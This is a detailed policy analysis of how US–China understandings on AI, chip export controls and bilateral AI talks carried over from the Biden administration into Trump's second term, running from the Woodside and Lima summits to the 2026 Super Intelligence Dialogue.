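# How US–China Understandings on AI Survive Changes of Administration

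## What was agreed at Woodside and Lima

The United States and China have two short understandings on artificial intelligence but no treaty. An understanding here is a shared position that governments record in summaries or statements, with no signed text and no legal force. Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, reached both at meetings. At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they backed talks between their governments on AI. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. Whether the understandings can outlast Biden's presidency depends partly on what they contained, and the two governments published different accounts of that.

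Those accounts are readouts, which are summaries that each government writes itself and can publish without the other's approval. A joint statement is stronger because both governments put their names to one text. The two governments issued no joint text on AI at Woodside or Lima, though they did issue one on climate the same week as Woodside. Their climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, released it on 14 November 2023, and Gupta (2024), in *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*, calls it "rare".

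The US and Chinese readouts are more informative read together than separately. Some passages of the two Woodside readouts, on climate and on the principles for the relationship, match almost word for word in English, and officials on both sides had presumably settled them in advance. It is fair to call matching passages an understanding, but a clause that only one government published is that government's account of the conversation.

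### Woodside: agreed talks, disputed purpose

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in a single sentence. The leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned AI four times in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), but never in connection with risk or safety. Xi named AI, alongside climate change, as a new area of common interest, then listed it again among fields for cooperation. According to the ministry, Biden offered stronger cooperation on climate, counternarcotics and AI, and the two presidents agreed to "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including government talks on AI and a working group on counternarcotics.

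The two statements overlap on the talks. Washington's gave them a purpose but introduced them with the soft phrase "affirmed the need", while Beijing's used the firmer "agreed" and gave no purpose. Some hours before the ministry's full text appeared, the state news agency Xinhua used firmer wording still. Its report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), had the leaders agreeing to "establish" the talks. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), by Huang, Kardon and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Matt Sheehan judged the Chinese statement "more vague" than the American one. He was right about the purpose of the talks, but the Chinese wording was a slightly stronger commitment to holding them.

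Neither government gave a date or an agenda for the talks, or named an agency to run them and keep their files. The White House listed ten areas for continued working-level consultations, from export control enforcement to disability issues, and AI was not among them. Sheehan pointed out that China's leadership had sent mixed messages about who would handle AI abroad. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the domestic rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit earlier that month. Gupta expected a working group to draw up rules keeping unsupervised AI out of the command of critical weapons, especially nuclear ones, but neither readout of Woodside connects AI with weapons.

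Each government could quickly check whether the other had kept its side of the counternarcotics deal from the same meeting. The day after the summit, Gupta reports, the US Commerce Department took a Chinese police forensic institute off its export blacklist, and China moved against suppliers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. No such check was possible on AI, because neither side had promised to do anything specific.

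### Lima: one sentence in common

A year later, the White House devoted three sentences to AI instead of one. Its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) compares as follows with the text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry (English) |
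|---|---|---|
| AI talks so far | "candid and constructive" | "candid and constructive" |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each side co-sponsored the other's | Each side co-sponsored the other's |
| Risks of AI systems | Leaders affirm the need to address them | Nothing |
| AI safety | Leaders affirm the need to improve it | Nothing |
| International cooperation | Leaders affirm the need to improve it | Leaders affirm the need to enhance it |
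| Benefits of AI | For all | For all |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed" the same need, in the same words |
| AI in the military field | Leaders stress the need to weigh the risks and develop it prudently and responsibly | Nothing |

For the second year in a row, the ministry left out risk and safety. It also left out the sentence on military AI, so the American text is the only evidence for a general US–China understanding on military uses of AI in 2024.

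The nuclear sentence is the exception. Both governments published the same English for the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", differing only in the opening verb, and the match was no accident. This human-control pledge, whose later history has its own section, does not mention AI. Its link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI in both readouts. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit by adding "instead of AI". In the Chinese-language report by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, the pledge is the last clause of a long sentence that begins with the dialogue on AI "governance" (*zhili*), a word missing from both English versions.

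The pledge requires little of either side. To "maintain" control is to continue current practice, and affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it. Neither readout defines human control or provides for anyone to check it. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the American side calling the result "an important statement", and "statement" is an accurate word for it.

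Even one government's text can vary between copies. The archived Biden White House site has the leaders promoting "AI for good for all", while the copy held by the American Presidency Project, an academic archive, has "AI for the good of all". The difference is unimportant, but a signed agreement would have an official text to settle it.

The two governments' accounts also differ on the handover. The Chinese ministry wrote that both sides were ready to ensure "a smooth transition of the relationship", and that Biden was prepared to step up dialogue during the transition period. The White House left both remarks out of its readout and called only for continued use of existing channels. Xi also told Biden that China was ready to work with a new administration, according to a Xinhua report cited by the German broadcaster DW. Trump had already been elected, so Beijing was also addressing its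 record of the meeting to him.

### What a new president inherits

A treaty binds the United States until somebody takes a formal step to end it. The understandings reached at Woodside and Lima were not binding in this way. Trump inherited two pages on a government website, plus whatever meetings and contacts officials had set up. The Lima page now carries a notice that it is historical material "frozen in time". He could repeat the words, drop them or replace them without having to notify anyone. Because there is nothing to withdraw from, such a commitment is most likely to lapse, meaning that it falls into disuse without any announcement, so its end is hard to date and easy to deny.

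Beijing, by contrast, calls what two heads of state have settled "leader-level consensus" and expects officials on both sides to carry it out. The Chinese readout of Woodside closes with both presidents instructing their teams to implement the "new vision" agreed there. Xi was still using this language with a different president in November 2026, when he met Trump at Shenzhen and called implementing the consensus of the two heads of state the key to keeping up momentum, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi has represented China at all of these meetings, so only Washington has had to pass the understandings from one leader to the next.

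Sheehan advised Washington in 2023 not to aim mainly for formal, binding agreements, arguing that each country's domestic rules were likely to do more for safety than any bilateral deal. He wanted the two governments to learn how each other's rules worked and to exchange good practice. By that standard, the thin agreement at Woodside was roughly right. But these exchanges depend on continued meetings, which a new administration can end by not scheduling the next round.

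Trump has met Xi four times since taking office, once in 2025 and three times in 2026. At the meetings in Beijing and Washington, they agreed to improve communication on AI-related risks, set up new trade bodies and extend the tariff truce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) that would meet by November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports an agreement on a line of communication for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing calls the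 talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi back government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first of those talks |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 20 January 2025 | Change of administration | Trump succeeds Biden; Xi remains in office |
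| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi meet for the first time in Trump's second term |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi meet; a bilateral Board of Trade follows |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | The two governments agree on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control; US officials report a wider agreement on AI in military decisions |

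### Three signs of durability

A commitment of this kind can last in three ways: leaders or officials repeat the words, the meetings take place, and behaviour matches the words. An outsider can look for each separately.

An older military channel shows that an agreement, the meetings held under it and the conduct it covers can diverge. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, US and Chinese naval and air officers discuss how to operate safely near each other. Gupta writes that they had met regularly since 1998, until Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The agreement remained in place, and at Woodside the leaders agreed to resume the meetings. The talks did not prevent dangerous encounters. In 2001, three years after they began, a US EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese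 fighter. Gupta also lists dangerous conduct by Chinese forces two decades later, including pointing lasers at aircraft and crossing the bows of ships. The maritime talks had an advantage over the AI talks promised at Woodside because they had a signed agreement with a name and a standing purpose, which the two militaries could return to after more than a year without meetings.

Repeated words are the easiest sign of survival to find and the easiest to overrate. A phrase that both governments publish in matching form is much better evidence than a similar idea in one official's interview. After the Shenzhen talks, Xinhua reported Xi's own appeal for the two countries to ensure AI "always remains under human control", which did not mention nuclear weapons. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched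 without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. That is broader than the Lima agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Officials were still discussing human control, but none of these accounts included the sentence that both governments had published in 2024.

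Meetings are harder to fake because they need a date, a place and two delegations, but they can end without settling anything. Behaviour matters most but is the hardest for outsiders to see. Governments keep the workings of their nuclear command secret, so no one outside can confirm that a person still makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. And a government that never intended to hand that decision to software would keep the Lima pledge even if its leaders had forgotten making it.

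## US policy on China and AI after January 2025: what changed and what stayed

Alongside the two understandings, which had no legal force, Biden left Trump a large body of legally binding rules meant to slow China's progress in AI. Trump kept most of them but changed how they worked. In January 2026 his administration created a way to sell some advanced chips to Chinese companies, and in November it extended the controls to data centres in other countries that serve Chinese customers.

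### The texts of AI dominance

The Trump administration set out its aims for AI between January and July 2025, in two executive orders, a speech and a plan. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and had directed the State Department to work with allies on a common framework for AI risks. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan. The order does not mention China or cooperation with any other country.

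Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and offered partnership to countries willing to regulate lightly. He did not name China, but he warned against "authoritarian regimes" that export subsidised technology, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He argued that deals with them never pay off in the long run. He promised to work with allies, partly to keep American AI and chips away from adversaries.

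On 23 July 2025 the White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which names China. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it proposed using American influence in those bodies to resist Chinese positions. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including location checks built into the chips, and for new controls on components for chipmaking machines. A government centre would test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. The plan did not propose talks with Beijing, the one AI item that both governments had endorsed at Woodside. The talks that began in Geneva in 2024 lapsed.

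None of these texts specified whether dominance meant refusing to sell China chips or selling it some. In the month the plan came out, officials approved sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and the plan encouraged freely downloadable AI models despite concerns that Beijing could benefit, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Semafor that leading the world in AI and keeping the most advanced technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, argued that sales themselves promoted American leadership. Both sides of the later dispute over chips could therefore claim to be carrying out the president's policy.

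### What became of Biden's measures

Trump dropped Biden's domestic AI policy at once and was much slower to touch the restrictions on China.

| Measure | Legal basis | Fate by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls (October 2022, expanded in 2023 and 2024) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through Commerce Department rules | Kept and changed: looser for some chips from January 2026, wider reach from November 2026 |
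| Checks on the customers of contract chipmakers (January 2025) | Same act | Kept: one deadline moved back in April 2026, terms tightened in November 2026 |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Same act | Dropped: Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Limits on outbound investment (order of August 2023, in force from January 2025) | Emergency economic powers, through Treasury rules | Kept and strengthened: Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2025 |
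| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | No statute of its own; an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency | Changed: a new name and purpose from June 2025 |
| Executive order on AI (October 2023) | The president's own authority, plus the Defense Production Act for company reporting | Dropped on 20 January 2025 |

The limits on US investment in Chinese technology are the best example of a restriction that grew stronger after the handover. Biden's order required Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and banned others. Trump could have revoked it by executive order but left it in place, and in December 2025 he signed an annual defence act in which Congress had included a statutory version covering more countries and technologies. The Treasury still writes the detailed rules, but a future president would need Congress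 to abolish the programme.

The AI Safety Institute survived, but its role changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to assess American and adversary AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation of American products. That September it published a critical evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Timing does not explain why the diffusion rule failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Three days later, BIS published its rule on contract chipmakers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Trump's officials kept that rule, and BIS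 (2026) only gave companies more time to meet one of its conditions.

The rule on chipmakers targeted China by closing a route through which Chinese designers could have foreign factories make their advanced chips. The diffusion rule would have controlled chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, as the National Law Review explained in May 2025, so it would also have restricted buyers in countries friendly to the United States. It was not due to take effect until 15 May 2025, so Trump's officials could drop it before any company had to comply. When they announced the decision, they also warned that using certain Ascend chips made by China's Huawei, or letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, could break US law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

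### From the H20 to the H200

The core of the export control system is a licence requirement. BIS first imposed it on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and refined the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). An exporter must apply for permission, and BIS judges the application under a published review policy. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". A president can therefore change how many chips reach China by changing the review policy, without changing the licence requirement.

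Trump's first reversal concerned the H20, a chip that Biden's officials had allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Semafor reports that Trump tightened the restrictions in spring 2025 and then assured Nvidia that it would get approval for its sales. Republican senator John Kennedy called the sales "a huge mistake", and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused Trump of helping a giant corporation make money. Republican senator Todd Young saw a case for the sales, since blocking a chip that is not among the most advanced could hand the market to Chinese companies.

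In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared the more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, had to be below 21,000. Exporters also had to show that American customers would not wait longer as a result, keep shipments to China and Macau within half the volume sold for use in the United States, and have each shipment tested at an independent American laboratory. The government was also to receive 25%, which press reports variously describe as a tariff, a fee or a share of revenue.

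The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing figures on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Commerce had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). More than 30% were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent, with 150,000 chips, had been on the list since January 2025, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on it when officials approved their licences. The Pentagon had added those three briefly in February 2026, then withdrawn them, and restored them only in June.

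Far fewer chips arrived than these approvals suggest. By May 2026 about ten companies had clearance but none had received an H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The obstacle at that stage was the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions on purchases, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Deliveries then began on a small scale. Business Today reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, before it stopped all such shipments, including those with US licences.

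### The cabinet dispute and the rule of 16 November

As a legal route opened for H200 sales to China, several cabinet members wanted Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. Officials suspected it of passing some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies.

Based on six unnamed sources, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department failed each time to carry it out. It also reports that Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer opposed Lutnick at the November meeting, where he warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted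 Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the rest.

The account of the Oval Office scene relies on anonymous sources, but the disagreement is on the record. Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, and that "Commerce has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* reported his claim that Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chip above the A100. That claim is hard to reconcile with a published rule that made sales of the much newer H200 possible. The White House said it had "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

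There is weaker evidence for another allegation, that Commerce approved some H200 licences over objections from the State, Energy and War departments. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) relays posts by Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations expert, who cited reporting in The Information, so the account is third-hand. If it is true, the review by other agencies that McGuire describes as a legal requirement did not stop Commerce.

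BIS released its new rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the agency said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* instead names Treasury and State as the agencies that helped draft the latest curbs. Either way, Lutnick's opponents largely wrote the rule that his department issued.

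It deals with a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. From 19 November an exporter needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other main provisions:

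- Computing power in linked data centres counts towards one total, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites.
- The control can reach chips already installed abroad. Operators above the limit before publication have 90 days to get a licence.
- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the companies involved file with BIS.
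- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American and the exporter reports each month.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

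The same document formally rescinded the diffusion rule, including its country tiers and its control on the files that hold a trained AI model. Yet a law firm's commentary on the new rule is titled *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026), which is a reasonable comparison. Biden's officials had concluded that controls on China would leak unless they also covered chips in other countries. Trump's officials dropped the rule built on that idea and, 18 months later, wrote a narrower one that depends on who uses the chips and on a short list of suspect destinations. Officials review applications under the data-centre rule case by case, so the number of chips it stops will again depend on their decisions.

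### Do restrictions outlast cooperation?

At the Lima meeting in November 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the team was urging its successors to keep the export controls. He expected some continuity because of the views on China of people such as Rubio, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden had himself largely kept the tariffs on Chinese goods from Trump's first term. Restrictions on China have therefore survived two consecutive changes of party in the White House, while the AI talks lapsed at the first change they faced.

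Export restrictions lasted partly because they need little to keep them going. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were in limbo amid near paralysis at the export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October a business lobby complained that BIS had slowed, and at times halted, its processing of applications, particularly for Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025). The controls held even though the agency's staff were struggling, which weakens the theory that permanent staff keep them alive. Exporters may not ship without a licence, so a paralysed agency blocks more trade than a working one. Restrictions also don't need Beijing's consent. Talks, by contrast, stop as soon as officials stop arranging them.

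That inertia helps keep existing rules in place and slows new restrictions. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, one reluctant department delayed curbs on Megaspeed for six months against the president's stated wishes.

The Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018, protects chip controls less than one might expect. It gives the executive branch lasting power to control exports but lets officials choose which chips to cover. Congress also exempted these rules from the usual public notice and comment period, so BIS could bring the H200 rule into force on the day it was published. Officials can therefore relax chip controls as easily as they can impose them. Limits on investment are safer now that Congress has written a programme into law.

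Restrictions on chip sales to China have had broad support in both parties, but that support has not been decisive. Republicans and Democrats both criticised the H20 sales, and five months later Trump cleared the H200 while his own party controlled Congress.

The clearest counter-example to the claim is the Trump administration's own Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions on firms on the US export blacklist to any foreign company at least half owned by them. China objected strongly and in October announced export controls on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Washington then suspended its rule in exchange for China suspending those controls (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). BIS (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and on that day the agency extended it to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires. The rule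 was in force for about six weeks and has since been a bargaining chip. China could not veto the rule, but its rare-earth controls gave it something to trade for a suspension. A similar trade may be harder for the older chip controls, which Greer said the two sides did not discuss at all at the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to CSIS.

Cooperation can also survive a change of president. Drug control was a main result of Woodside, and three years later, under a different US president, the Chinese readout of Shenzhen again included a promise of more cooperation on it. AI talks are back on the agenda too, under a new name.

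The claim therefore holds only in part. The licence requirement for advanced chips has lasted under both presidents, but the number of chips the US government is willing to license has changed even within one presidency. The evidence for the claim is also limited to two changes of party, during a period when both parties were becoming more hostile to China.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They are likely to push for tighter restrictions on chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were "signalling strongly" that they would press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on high-end AI chips, and that Beijing sensed trouble ahead.

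Many Republicans will join them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to release the H200 figures. The act therefore lets Congress expose lax licensing as well as authorising controls. Kennedy wanted Lutnick to testify, under subpoena if necessary, and Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, told him to preserve his records. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of failing to enforce "its own controls", in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

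Passing a law will be harder than holding a hearing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as *A Political Shakeup* (2026), by the law firm Akin, points out. Akin expects Democrats to have more leverage through spending bills and other bills that Congress has to pass. Congress has made China policy this way before. The 2018 export control act and the 2025 investment limits both became law as part of annual defence bills.

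Their Senate majority also gives Democrats a say over who runs export controls. CNN has reported that some of Trump's advisers are discussing whether Lutnick should stay, and NPR notes that any new cabinet member will need some Democratic votes for a permanent appointment. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a week before the trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire.

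## The government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China promised at Woodside to hold government talks on AI, and they held one meeting in Biden's remaining fourteen months in office. Trump's officials held no such talks in 2025. In September 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue. Each government calls it by a different name, and the Treasury Secretary leads the American side.

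### Geneva, 14 May 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva six months after Woodside, and each government again published its own account. The table shows the White House account beside the Chinese foreign ministry's, as reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
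| Other bodies | Commerce Department | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Main message | AI has to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" if countries are to benefit from it | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and the UN should be the main channel for governing it |
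| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China in AI |
| Description of the talks | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional, and constructive" |

In 2023 it was unclear which Chinese body would handle AI diplomacy. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry among its delegates.

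The Americans had come to discuss risk and safety. The Chinese delegation accepted that subject, and its ministry wrote of "AI technology risks", though it had left the word "risks" out of its account of Woodside. But the delegation also raised global governance, on which the two governments have different aims, and objected to American restrictions.

Opinions of the meeting were restrained. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that calm discussion was itself a meaningful step for two such rivals. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the talks' outcomes "modest".

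Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Sullivan in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and the Chinese press release afterwards pointed to a second AI meeting, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That meeting had not taken place when Biden left office less than five months later.

Neither government appears to have explained why there was no second meeting. Trump's team cannot be the whole reason, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to arrange one. Neither government's account of the first meeting included a date or a task for the next, so there was no deadline to miss. The American chairs were also unlikely to outlast the administration, because Chhabra worked on the president's staff and Center was only acting in his post. Yang ran a permanent department of a Chinese ministry, and China's government was not about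 to change.

During the transition, one person urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the AI talks with China. This person, quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem particularly interested. This is one recollection from 2026, but it fits what the administration published in 2025, which contained no proposal for talks with Beijing.

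### AI at the edge of a trade relationship

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the last official AI dialogue took place in May 2024. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

Only the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting at Busan on 30 October 2025 is known to have mentioned AI. Xi listed it between anti-money laundering and infectious diseases as a field where the two countries could work together, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). The list did not include resuming the Geneva talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described Busan as a trade and economic deal, and opened with Chinese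 commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American chip companies and access to China's market.

Economic officials, meanwhile, were in regular contact. On 5 December 2025 Bessent and Greer held a video call with He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade talks with the United States, to discuss how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed at Busan and in a phone call on 24 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) does not mention AI, but the AI talks later moved into this channel.

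### Beijing announces a dialogue

American interest returned in spring 2026. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* said the debut of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both capitals and caused the change. Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, the two governments quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. On the Sunday before the visit, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in many other areas.

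The two governments then gave very different accounts of the summit. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the two countries leading AI powers at a briefing on 19 May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued on 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, Iran, North Korea and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House gave no reason for the omission. The AI talks may have been too unsettled to announce, or they may not have suited a document addressed to "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry".

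Analysts gave the AI agreement more weight than the White House did. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranked the AI discussion among the summit's most important results. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. For four months, though, Beijing's published record of the agreement was much fuller than Washington's.

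Officials planned talks for mid-September, ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side was worried that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough. This was a new kind of concern, since the Chinese delegation in Geneva had complained that American rules held China back. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations would be an important start.

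Bessent, who was also negotiating tariffs, was now in charge of the AI talks. He met Chinese officials on the weekend before the summit, and Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel.

### One dialogue under two names

The White House announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had "established" it to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted by Stan, and the next exchange would take place by November 2026. In the Chinese outcome document, as summarised in *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* from Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, the two sides agree to establish a China–U.S. AI Dialogue, also for an exchange on risks and benefits, with the next dialogue in November.

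These texts are much closer to each other than the two accounts of Woodside were. Both governments gave the same purpose and nearly the same date for the talks, and both recorded the incident channel. Beijing also included risk, which the Chinese foreign ministry had left out of its texts on Woodside and Lima. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they were presumably counting the September talks as the first.

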